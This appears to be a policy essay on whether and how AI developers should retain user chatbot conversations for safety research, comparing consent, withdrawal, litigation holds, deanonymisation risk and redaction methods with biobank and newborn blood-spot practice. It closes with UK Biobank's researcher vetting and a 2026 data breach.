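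But anyone who opens a saved conversation can immediately learn far more than they could from a tube of serum, which reveals little until someone tests it, and then mainly what the test measures. A chat may describe a friend's affair or a colleague's drinking. Blood can also expose other people, since DNA carries information about relatives, but it doesn't name them. Removing a tube's label hides the donor reasonably well from a researcher, whereas the text of a chat may identify the user without any label.

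That makes the right to withdraw more important. Wilkins and Wells say that a laboratory must destroy a sample if the patient understands the consequences and still insists, although in Scotland blocks and slides belong to the hospital. Chatbot users have at least as strong a claim over their conversations. A developer should have no such right over its weights or test transcripts, because the developer would be the one under investigation.

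Missouri's ten-year delay suggests a compromise for test transcripts. A developer might reasonably object to outsiders reading its recent tests, which can reveal trade secrets or methods of attack, but this information loses value as models age. A rule could let researchers see most transcripts after perhaps two years, and sooner after a serious incident. The same delay wouldn't work for user conversations, because details such as a person's medical history stay sensitive after the model is out of date.

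Medicine's 30-year retention period is a poor guide for either models or logs. Laboratories keep tissue blocks that long mainly because a living patient may need them again, and few people will ever need a developer's copy of an old chat for their own care. The retention period for AI records should depend on how long harms take to appear. The known break-ins were discovered within about seven months, but if a chatbot's bad advice led to a disease that develops as slowly as MS, logs kept for even five years could be deleted before the first patients were diagnosed.

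## Can people consent to research that has not been designed yet?

Someone who typed a question into a chatbot in 2026 can't have agreed to a particular study designed in 2029. Biobanks have the same problem with stored blood. Many ask donors to agree once to a general kind of future research, under rules that donors can read in advance.

### What each form of consent asks of a donor

Until the late 1990s, researchers often treated stored tissue as an object connected to a disease and gave little thought to the person it came from. By the mid-2000s, they generally accepted that they needed that person's consent (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024, *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*). They still disagree about how much the person has to know before consenting.

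| Form of consent | What the donor decides | What happens when someone proposes a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Whether to join one described study | Researchers have to ask again |
| Tiered | Which categories of research to allow, such as cancer only | Researchers can go ahead if the study fits a chosen category |
| Broad | Whether to allow future research within stated limits | An ethics committee usually checks the limits, and nobody asks the donor |
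| Blanket | Whether to allow any research at all | Researchers can go ahead |
| Dynamic | Preferences on a website, which the donor can change at any time | It depends on those preferences, and the site may ask about each study |

Specific consent gives donors the most control, but a biobank with half a million donors would have to contact all of them about every study and leave out anyone who didn't reply. Dynamic consent makes asking easier, but it risks consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop thinking about them, as happens with cookie notices on websites.

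### Broad consent in US and European law

The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally supported research, has allowed broad consent to future research since a revision took effect in 2018. Researchers must describe the types of research they may do, the information or samples they may use, and the kinds of institution that may receive them. They must also explain the foreseeable risks, the right to withdraw, and how long the material may be used, which can be indefinitely. Unless they plan to tell participants about each study, they must warn them that they won't be told the details and might have refused some studies if asked.

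*Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) explains that an institutional review board (the ethics committee of a university or hospital) usually checks that each later study falls within the original consent. If a donor refuses broad consent, the board can't later waive the consent requirement for that person's identifiable material. But American researchers can avoid these requirements by de-identifying the material, after which they need no consent, notice or outside review. That would be a poor model for chatbots, because a conversation can identify someone even after their name is removed. The Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subjects research, also doesn't generally apply to a company that studies its own product with its own money.

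European law requires a more specific request. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Recital 33, an explanatory passage, supports consent to areas of scientific research, but the European Data Protection Board has said that researchers can't rely on broad consent for every kind of unspecified future study. Rothstein and colleagues conclude that researchers must narrow the request to particular areas and types of question. A request to use conversations for "AI safety" might therefore be too broad, while a request to use them for research on dangerous medical advice from chatbots would be more likely to meet the standard.

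Neither UK Biobank nor the EU's new European Health Data Space requires consent to expire. People who join UK Biobank agree to long-term use of their health records "even after my incapacity or death". The European Health Data Space instead limits researchers, who will get access to electronic health records for at most ten years at a time, with a possible ten-year extension, and will have to work in a secure research environment.

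### Is agreement to unknown studies informed?

Defenders of broad consent say a donor can reasonably agree to a process without knowing about each study, much as people give money to a charity without approving every grant. In most biobank research, the main risk to donors is a leak of private information. That risk depends more on how the biobank stores and releases data than on whether a researcher is studying asthma or arthritis, so donors can understand it when they sign.

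Critics reply that donors care about more than privacy. Someone might gladly help cancer researchers but object to helping the military. An ethics committee that checks a study against the wording of the consent form still can't know whether a particular donor would have minded.

Values and circumstances also change. Rothstein and colleagues imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives researchers permanent access to present and future health records. Years later, the records include mental illness or domestic violence. The donor can still withdraw, but few people remember a form they signed decades ago. Rothstein and colleagues would limit access to new records to a period such as five years, after which the biobank would have to ask again. If a donor had moved away and didn't answer, researchers would keep the sample and older records but lose access to new ones.

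This is a good compromise, and it would be even easier for a chatbot company, which can remind users the next time they log in. Barnes and colleagues want donors to be able to look up every study that has used their sample, with a blockchain to store the list and an AI model to explain it. An ordinary account page would provide most of the same benefits, although users would have to trust the developer to keep the list honestly.

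The critics are right that broad consent is weaker than consent to a known study. It is still defensible if its stated limits rule out the uses people are most likely to object to, someone independent enforces those limits, and donors can find out what research is being done. Without those conditions, it is close to blanket consent.

There is some evidence that people distinguish broad consent from blanket consent, which differs mainly in having no restrictions or ethics review. For *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, Masiye, Jaoko and Rennie (2023) explained four forms of consent to people involved in medical research in Malawi, which doesn't allow broad consent, and South Africa, which does. In 23 of 34 interviews, people preferred broad or tiered consent to specific consent. Twelve favoured specific consent, and some people gave more than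 one preference. Very few wanted blanket consent.

However, those 34 people were interviewed as officials, funders, ethics committee members and representatives of patients and communities, not as donors. The 44 research participants took part in six focus groups, four of which preferred broad or tiered consent. These participants had already agreed to join a study, so they were probably more trusting than people who had refused. The results are weak evidence of how chatbot users would answer.

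### What happened to newborn blood spots

The closest precedent for keeping chatbot conversations is the storage of blood from newborn screening, which most parents never thought of as a donation. Hospitals in every US state prick babies' heels and put drops of blood on a paper card, which a laboratory tests for rare diseases. Several states kept the leftover blood for years and used it for other purposes, and parents sued.

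Texas began storing the cards for research in 2002 without telling parents. After some of them sued, the state health department agreed to destroy every sample taken before 27 May 2009, as The Texas Tribune's *DSHS Will Destroy Blood Spots* (2009) reported. Privacy campaigners then tried to save the collection by proposing to ask the families for consent electronically, and the parents who had sued were willing to drop the settlement. But in February 2010 The Texas Tribune revealed that the department had given hundreds of the samples to an Armed Forces laboratory, which was building a DNA database to identify missing persons and solve old crimes. The parents withdrew their offer, and the state sent more than 5 million blood spots to an incinerator, as The Texas Tribune's *DNA Destruction* (2010) reported.

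The department had been reluctant to reopen the settlement, so the rescue might have failed even without the scandal. It said it had settled because losing in court would have endangered newborn screening itself. Texas now keeps the cards for up to two years by default, according to Texas DSHS's *Storage and Use of Newborn Screening Blood Spots* (2024), and can use them in that time to check its tests and do some public health studies. If a parent agrees, it keeps them for up to 25 years and outside researchers can use them.

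Michigan's dispute, which Judge Griffin (2025) recounts in *Kanuszewski, et al. v. Mich. Dep’t of Health & Hum. Servs*, lasted much longer. The state kept one of each baby's blood spots in its laboratory in case the family needed it, and sent the other four or five to a nonprofit biobank under a code number. State rules allow storage for up to 100 years. Since May 2010, the state has asked parents for permission to use the spots in research, but not for permission to store them. The state health department allows research on older samples unless the family or the grown-up child objects. The biobank holds spots from more than four million people.

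Four parents sued Michigan on behalf of themselves and their nine children. In 2022 the state agreed to destroy more than 3 million blood spots, according to CBS News' *Michigan To Destroy Some Blood Spots In Fight Over Consent*. The state had kept these spots for the families' own use, so the settlement removed the samples most likely to help a child and left the research collection in place. The trial court also found that the state hadn't obtained informed consent, even from parents who had signed the research form. In 2023 it ordered the state to offer the four parents the return or destruction of their children's remaining spots and data.

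On 25 June 2025 the appeals court reversed the rulings in the parents' favour. It held that storing a blood spot isn't medical care, so the state hadn't interfered with parents' right to direct their children's care. It also held that the research wasn't a search, because researchers received only coded samples and learned nothing private about any particular child. It rejected the claim that the state had unlawfully seized the blood because the parents hadn't shown that they owned it. The court never decided whether the parents' consent had been informed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Won’t Consider Michigan Newborn Blood Screening Case*, 2026). The state had already returned the plaintiffs' spots. According to MDHHS's *Michigan BioTrust for Health*, the state now destroys spots after 35 years.

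Parents sued in November 2023 over New Jersey's policy of keeping babies' blood spots for 23 years. In June 2024, the state shortened this to two years for babies who test negative and ten for those who test positive, and restricted police access. A federal judge dismissed the parents' claims in August 2025 but let them amend, then dismissed the amended claims on 30 October 2026. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *New Jersey defends blood-sample retention; parents demand consent* (2026). The state says it still has these children's samples only because the parents asked it to preserve them for the lawsuit.

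The parents in Michigan and New Jersey have mostly lost in court, but all three states changed their practices. The rulings should give AI developers little reassurance, since the Michigan court relied on the samples being anonymous and conversations are much harder to anonymise. Notice & Comment's *Newborn Screening Programs*, an article on a law journal's blog, argues that a reasonable expectation of privacy should be enough for a claim, whether or not the parents own the blood.

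The article also gives good reason to doubt that oversight always works. By July 2023, Michigan's programme had approved every release of blood spots for 11 years, and it had no known record of how many samples had gone to outside researchers. Donors who agree to a governed process are entitled to expect better records.

### Why conversations are harder

Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is a much weaker form of consent than joining a biobank, because people have to accept the terms to use the chatbot but lose nothing by turning down UK Biobank. Users want help with a letter or a rash, and few will read a long document about data first. Even if a developer mentions research in its terms, it can't reasonably treat a click on "accept" as a decision to donate data. It would need to ask separately, in a few plain sentences, and let people who say no keep using the chatbot.

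Better wording on a consent form can't secure the consent of other people a user mentions. If a woman asks a chatbot how to help her brother with his drinking, she can agree to share her side of the story, but he hasn't agreed to anything. UK Biobank avoids much of this problem by collecting only coded health data. Even though its volunteers have signed a consent form, it doesn't collect letters or doctors' notes of conversations with patients. A chat is much more like those notes than like a diagnosis code. Protecting the brother requires rules that apply whatever his sister chose, such as a ban on trying to identify or contact anyone mentioned in a chat.

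Children use chatbots, sometimes without telling the company their age. In the blood spot programmes, a parent decides, and Michigan lets the child change the decision at 18. A developer could do the same for teenagers' accounts, but a parent who has to approve the storage of a chat may want to read it, and some teenagers ask chatbots about things they can't discuss at home. Excluding children altogether would make it harder to study harm to them. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude accounts known to belong to children from long-term general archives, keep records of confirmed serious failures under tighter rules, and give the young person a choice at 18.

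Consent is more complicated when people use a model through another business. A hospital that builds an app on someone else's model usually has a contract limiting what the developer can store, and may have promised its patients confidentiality. The patients may not know which company made the model. The hospital can't consent to research for them by signing a contract, so it would have to ask them or have some other legal authority to share their conversations. If lawmakers want retention requirements to override these contracts, they should say so in the law and require the hospital to tell its patients.

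### Opt-in, opt-out or no choice

A developer can keep conversations only from people who agree to it (opt-in), or from everyone except those who object (opt-out). A law could also require the developer to keep a sample without asking anyone. Medicine has precedents for this. Doctors have to report certain infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees, and under the Common Rule a review board can waive consent for low-risk research that would be impracticable if consent were required.

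The choice between opt-in and opt-out consent affects what researchers find. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of whom ask about their health, and it gives dangerous advice to 1,000 of the people who ask, so the true rate is one user in 1,000. People with health questions are probably more cautious about sharing, so assume that 10% of them opt in, compared with 30% of other users. Under an opt-out system, assume that 20% of people with health questions opt out, compared with 5% of other users.

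| How the developer gets the records | Users in the archive | Users with dangerous advice | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 280,000 | 100 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Opt-out | 935,000 | 800 | About 1 in 1,170 |
| Random 1% required by law, with no choice | 10,000 | About 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The opt-in archive understates the rate of the problem by a factor of almost three. The percentages are invented, but this pattern is likely whenever the people most at risk are also the most private. If the developer also knows how many users asked about health, researchers can correct for this by counting each of the 100 cases ten times. That works here only because the example assumes that users who asked about health got dangerous advice equally often whether they agreed or refused. If people with the most worrying conversations refused more often, the corrected figure would still be too low.

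The opt-in archive has ten times as many cases as the compulsory sample, which makes it much more useful for finding the cause of a failure. With only about ten cases, the compulsory sample also gives a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Researchers would do best with a small random sample to measure how common a failure is and a larger volunteer archive to study why it happens. Volunteers could also agree to share their whole histories, which would be hard to justify taking without consent.

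Texas's current rules for blood spots have a similar structure, with short storage for everyone and much longer storage for those who agree. For conversations, the compulsory part should be small and brief, and the developer should announce it prominently. Calling compulsory storage consent would be dishonest. The argument for it is that the research is valuable and that letting people opt out would make the results misleading. The public can reject that argument only if it knows about the practice. Texas parents learned about the storage years after it began, and some of the damage came from that secrecy, which a legal power to keep records wouldn't have prevented.

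An opt-out system is a compromise, but it can easily become compulsory in practice because people can't refuse something they have never heard of. It is more defensible if people see the choice on screen before storage begins and can easily find it later. The European Health Data Space will let people opt out of research use of their electronic health records, with some exceptions.

### What withdrawal can undo

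A developer can fully honour a withdrawal only while it knows where every copy is. Texas could not destroy at least 8,800 of the blood samples covered by its settlement because they had already left the department's possession, according to The Texas Tribune. If researchers study conversations only inside a secure research environment, there are fewer copies to track down. The developer also has to keep a protected link between each record and its account so that it can find the records a user wants withdrawn. Irreversible de-identification can make withdrawal impossible by removing that link, even though it sounds like the safer choice.

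If someone withdraws consent after researchers have analysed their conversation, the researchers normally stop using it but leave finished results unchanged. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei takes this approach to biobanks. Removing one chat from a published count of 10,000 would not noticeably improve its author's privacy, and repeated corrections would make the count hard to check. A published quotation, however, can keep exposing the person who wrote it, so researchers should ask before printing anyone's words, even if they have permission to study them.

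Many withdrawals could also bias the archive, particularly if people delete the conversations that went worst. The developer could keep a count of withdrawn records by month and model version, which would show researchers how much is missing without preserving anyone's text. Users who tried to get help with an attack shouldn't be able to erase the evidence by withdrawing, so records in an active investigation need an exception. The exception should end with the investigation, because otherwise developers could use it to keep any records they wanted.

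Training is much harder to reverse. Training a model on a conversation changes its weights very slightly, and those changes are mixed with changes from huge amounts of other text. Deleting the conversation doesn't undo them. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" material, but the surest remedy is to retrain from an earlier checkpoint without the conversation, which few developers would do for one user. A duty to preserve old models would make the problem worse, because the archived weights would still contain whatever the model had learned.

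### Safety research and training need separate permission

Developers currently tend to combine consent to safety research with consent to product development. Anthropic stores ordinary Claude chats for five years, and OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations, only if users let the company use their chats to train or improve its models. A user who is willing to help researchers find dangerous medical advice, but doesn't want a company to build its next product from their chats, has no obvious way to choose only the first.

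Separate settings for training and research would fix this. They might also make the research archive more representative, because people who object to training could still contribute. A developer would have to keep the archive apart from its training data and let an outside auditor check that it had, since users cannot tell what went into a model.

Some work will fall between safety research and training. A developer might train a safety filter on archived conversations and call it safety research. The developer should first have to get users' permission for training, even if the purpose is good, because the filter could retain private details that users can no longer withdraw.

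## Can stored conversations be kept private?

A user may agree to have their conversations used only for safety research, but that agreement doesn't bind a court. The closest thing so far to a test of compulsory retention came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They asked for ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

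### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge managing the evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so. Her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May required it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

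The retention requirement covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use through the API. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt, as were API customers with zero-retention terms. OpenAI put the retained chats in a separate system that only a few legal and security staff could open. But it waited more than three weeks to tell users, who kept opening "temporary" chats without knowing that OpenAI was retaining them.

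OpenAI argued that the order broke its promises to users and that keeping billions of extra records was out of proportion to the case. The digital rights group EFF agreed, pointing out that 19 US states and the European Union protect a right to delete personal data. It also objected to the theory that people who delete chats are probably hiding infringement. Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's decisions, was not persuaded. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he ruled on 26 June that it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats to hide infringement. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reported that he also suggested OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

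Whether deleted chats differ from the rest also matters to safety researchers. Wang had the two sides test this on a sample, but the result is blacked out in the public version of the publishers' later court brief.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the court approved in October, ended the continuing duty as of 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. A chat that someone in Ohio deleted in June 2025 might therefore still have been stored a year later.

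### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that proposal on 7 November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

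OpenAI compared the order to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. It also distinguished the order from a music publishers' case against Anthropic. *OpenAI slams court order that lets NYT read 20 million complete user chats* reports that the logs in that case were single prompts with single answers, while OpenAI's were whole conversations. The distinction is sound because people reveal more about themselves over twenty messages than in one.

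In a joint filing, the publishers' lawyers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Only the publishers' lawyers and experts would see the conversations, and a protective order bars them from disclosing the text or using it commercially. They wanted to measure how often people ask ChatGPT about the news, which requires ordinary conversations as well as relevant ones, as does a study of failure rates. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, said he could not imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. He added that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

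Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls the government had recorded. Users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, he reasoned, and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. A retention duty would make it normal for developers to keep many more conversations.

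In a July 2026 brief asking the court to punish OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) say that the first version of the data OpenAI handed over, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). According to the publishers' brief, OpenAI had compiled two sets, of 78 million and 10 million, for its own tests of whether ChatGPT repeated protected text. It had assembled the larger set, already de-identified, by June 2023, six months before the Times sued.

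The brief also accuses OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its logs, and of continuing to delete them after the May 2025 order. It says that more than a million of the 20 million chosen conversations disappeared before OpenAI produced the sample, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and win without proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions by early December. Whoever is right, anyone drawing a research sample should copy the records on the day they choose them.

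### Could a law keep the archive out of court?

OpenAI collected those 78 million conversations to test its product, and its opponents in a lawsuit will now use them. A safety archive would attract the same demands on a larger scale. Divorce lawyers, insurers and employers might each want a few conversations from it. A random 1% of a year's ChatGPT traffic is about 9 billion messages, probably in hundreds of millions of conversations.

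Police already ask for chat records. In 2025, US investigators obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT account of someone suspected of running child-abuse websites, after the suspect described some prompts to an undercover agent. Few people would object to that search, but a prosecutor could use the same power against a woman who asked about abortion in a state that bans it. Governments can also decide to use an archive for a new purpose, as Texas did with its newborn blood spots.

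Since 1970, American medical researchers have had a partial solution, the certificate of confidentiality. It forbids them to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about a participant in any federal, state or local legal proceeding unless the participant consents. Studies funded by the National Institutes of Health have received one automatically since 2017, and others can apply. In an early test, prosecutors investigating a murder demanded photographs of patients at a New York methadone clinic because a witness thought she had seen the killer there. The clinic's director refused, and in 1973 the state's highest court upheld his refusal.

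Congress could pass a law giving an AI safety archive similar protection. A state law would be weaker, since it could not reliably bind a federal court or federal investigators. Neither law would bind a foreign government with power over the developer's office in that country.

The medical model has other limits. It protects the researchers' copy, but a litigant can still subpoena the same diagnosis from a hospital's ordinary files. Similarly, a protected archive would not protect the logs a developer keeps for its own business, so a litigant would ask for those instead. Certificates also don't prevent hacking or override laws that require reporting outside court, such as those on infectious diseases. Courts have tested certificates only a few times, and a defendant who needs a record to prove their innocence may have a constitutional claim to it.

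A complete ban on using the archive in court would also protect the developer, since some of the evidence would be against it. If wrong dosing advice injured 50 people, they would need to show that the company's model gave it. A better law would bar anyone from using an archived conversation against the user who wrote it or the people mentioned in it. Users could still release their own chats, and courts could still see failure counts and the developer's test transcripts. The law would need to take effect before the archive opened, because users can't take back what a court has already seen.

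### Why removing names is not enough

Privacy researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. By one classic estimate, ZIP code, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. Free text contains many more such facts. Until recently someone had to read the text and search for the person by hand, but language models now do this for a few dollars.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt. The researchers acknowledge that people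 who publish a link to their CV are easier to find than people who are hiding, so the rate would be lower for most pseudonymous users.

They also tried transcripts closer to chatbot logs, using interviews Anthropic had published in which an AI asked scientists about their work. Some details had been redacted. Of the 33 scientists who discussed past research, the agent appears to have identified nine. It also named two people whose published careers didn't fit the transcripts. Tianshi Li had earlier identified six out of 24. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, because the true names are secret.

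To get around that, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a test with known answers. They gathered facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, using web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an imaginary interview with each one. They then removed all personal names and asked AI models to identify the person in each interview. The five best set-ups succeeded 47–48% of the time. Six of the stronger set-ups were right on 89–97% of the answers they marked as confident, so an attacker could discard the other answers and keep a mostly accurate list.

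Even with web search switched off, three models that anyone can download still named 15–28% of the people from memory. Anyone can run these models on a private computer, where no company can refuse or notice the request.

The people in this test had an unusually large presence online. Wen and Li studied a more ordinary group by searching all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, most of them with people in general occupations. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to repeated checking. Many chats would reveal less to an attacker than an interview about someone's job, though a chat with a pasted CV would reveal more. But even if a model could identify the user in only one conversation in a thousand, it could do so in 20,000 of the 20 million conversations in the copyright case.

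The risk also grows while the records are in storage, as newer models get better at identification. On a subset of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. If developers de-identify a conversation this year and keep it for five years, the de-identification has to hold up against the models available in 2031.

### What each safeguard protects and destroys

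Suppose a woman asks a health chatbot how much of a medicine to take. She says that she is the only vet on a small Scottish island, that she has a rare blood disorder, and that her brother Callum was meant to drive her to the hospital but has been drinking. She gives her weight as "7st 4" (7 stone 4 pounds, or about 46 kilograms). The model reads this as 74 kilograms and recommends a dose 60% too high. Four other people get similar advice for the same reason. An investigator who sees "7st 4" can find the cause in minutes, especially if the old model is available to rerun, but without that text the error looks random.

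Basic redaction would remove Callum's name and the island's but leave the weight. It would also leave "the only vet" and the blood disorder, which might be enough to find her. Wen and Li used the 143 interviews to measure how much several forms of redaction helped. At least one model had already identified each person in this subset, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but much too high as a general estimate of risk.

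| What Wen and Li changed | Share of characters changed | Identified, average of 12 set-ups | Identified by the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | – | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masked names, places and similar terms with a standard tool | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked them, then paraphrased the text | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removed passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
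| Replaced identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The stronger methods are also the most likely to make the vet's conversation useless as evidence. A paraphrasing model might turn "7st 4" into "46 kg", and a rerun would then give the right dose. A program that substituted a false weight might preserve the fault if it wrote "9st 2", but not if it wrote "58 kg". Several of Wen and Li's attackers also noticed that the false facts clashed with the rest of the interview, dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person. OpenAI's 950 redactions per conversation would probably have removed the weight along with most other numbers.

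Asking the AI model to respect privacy is not enough. When given that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but its searches still turned up the person's name for 62% of the interviews. A research system that uses AI to read conversations should therefore block web searches. The search terms alone can reveal someone's story to an outside company.

Keeping keys separately leaves the text intact. The archive replaces the vet's account name with a random code, and another organisation holds the list that connects the two. The archive can also encrypt the conversation and give that organisation the decryption key, so a thief who copies the archive can't read the conversation. Researchers with permission can still see everything, including the weight, and the developer can still find the record if the vet withdraws. But the random code doesn't hide her from anyone who reads the conversation,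 and a court can order both organisations to cooperate. The main advantage is that destroying the key at the end makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups.

Aggregation lets researchers study conversations without reading the text themselves. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, has Claude summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users or conversations, and has Claude describe the rest. The system also checks for private details that the earlier steps missed. Researchers might learn, for example, that thousands of people ask about doses and that many of them mention their weight.

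The first step drops the weight unless someone has told Claude to record units of measurement. If the minimum group size is 25 users, the five people who got the wrong dose are also dropped, or merged into a larger group about medication. Clio is well suited to finding common problems nobody has thought to look for. It can't explain a rare one, though it may help researchers decide where to look while the original conversations still exist.

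Differential privacy adds a mathematical guarantee that any published result is almost as likely with a given person's data as without it. The archive chooses a number, ε (epsilon), and the probability of a result with that person's data can be at most e^ε times the probability without it, and vice versa. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. To publish a count under this guarantee, the archive adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, assuming each person can change the count by at most one.

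With ε = 1, the published count is within three of the true count 95% of the time. That error hardly matters if 350 people got bad advice, but if five did, the archive might report anything from two to eight. Researchers also couldn't tell from the count why the advice was bad. The privacy guarantee weakens with each question. Twenty questions at ε = 1 add up to a total ε of 20, and e^20, about 485 million, is worthless as a limit on what an attacker could learn. The archive therefore has to restrict the number of questions, but researchers investigating an unexplained failure tend to ask many.

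Developers could also have a model write synthetic conversations that resemble the real ones and let researchers study those. This works for testing software or teaching students, but it is much less useful for the vet's case, because a model that has learned what dosing questions usually look like will mostly write weights in kilograms or pounds. Training the model with differential privacy deliberately limits how much it can learn from five people. A synthetic conversation close enough to the original to keep "7st 4" may also keep the reference to the island's only vet. Wen and Li's interviews were all synthetic, and the models identified nearly half of the real people behind them.

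Deletion is the only safeguard that works against thieves, police, litigants and future AI models, provided it reaches every copy. It also destroys more information than any other safeguard, but investigators may no longer need the conversation by the time it is deleted. Once they know that the model misreads stones and pounds, they can write a test prompt containing only "I weigh 7st 4" and a request for a dose. The test includes nothing about the vet, her illness or her brother, so they can keep it indefinitely and run it on every later model. Until they know the cause, however, they can't tell which details are safe to remove.

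A sensible archive would keep the full text of a small sample of conversations, encrypted and for a limited time, and let researchers read it only inside a secure research environment. Published counts would have added noise or minimum group sizes. The archive would reduce each explained failure to a short test and delete the remaining text on schedule. It could keep records of confirmed but unexplained failures longer, with someone reviewing each extension.

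A court can still order a developer to keep conversations it would otherwise delete, as Judge Wang did in 2025. The law should at least require developers to tell users about such an order within a few days, so that users can decide what to type next.

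## Who should decide which researchers get access?

Biobanks usually leave this decision to an access committee, which reviews researchers' proposals and sets the terms for using the material. UK Biobank's procedures are among the best documented, but they failed in April 2026. Anyone designing an AI archive should study that failure first.

### How UK Biobank vets researchers

Under UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022), any "bona fide" researcher can apply to do health-related research that is in the public interest. Universities, charities, governments and companies in any country apply on the same terms. Applicants register with a CV and a list of publications, and staff check who they are and where they work. Applicants then submit a plain-language summary of the project, its aims and methods, and the names of everyone involved. They don't need a hypothesis, but UK Biobank will reject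 a request to study "anything about everything".

UK Biobank staff can approve an ordinary data request themselves and list it for the committee, which meets four times a year. The committee considers requests that staff want to refuse or that raise contentious issues. It also considers every request to contact participants and every request for blood and other samples, which can run out. A board member chairs it, and UK Biobank lists other members from universities and research institutes, with an ethicist as adviser. The reviewers question the science only if a proposal is untenable, absurd or unethical.

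UK Biobank says three years of access costs £3,000 to £9,000 depending on the data, or £500 for students and researchers in lower-income countries. Computing costs extra. The researcher's institution must sign a standard contract that forbids passing on the data or trying to identify anyone. Researchers must publish their findings within six months of finishing. They send UK Biobank a copy two weeks beforehand but don't need its approval.

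Most UK Biobank projects get no separate ethics review. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) explains that an ethics committee approved UK Biobank as a whole in April 2021, on condition that UK Biobank vets researchers properly. Individual projects rely on that approval unless they involve contacting participants. The next review was due in April 2026, the month of the breach, but UK Biobank asked for and got a six-month extension.

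Refused applicants can ask for reconsideration within three months, but the request goes to the same committee or to the board above it. After a second refusal, they usually can't submit the same proposal for a year. UK Biobank says it blocked the Human Diversity Foundation because its members were not bona fide researchers. UK Biobank can also suspend or ban institutions that break the rules.

### The 2026 breach

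On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff checked more than 160 listings and found three that seemed to offer participants' records, including one for all 500,000 volunteers (UK Biobank, *Oversight Committee Report*, 2026). The records had no names or addresses, but a minister said they might include month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and mental health (Hallam 2026, in *UK*). Alibaba removed the listings. By 23 April, UK Biobank had suspended researchers' access (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026).

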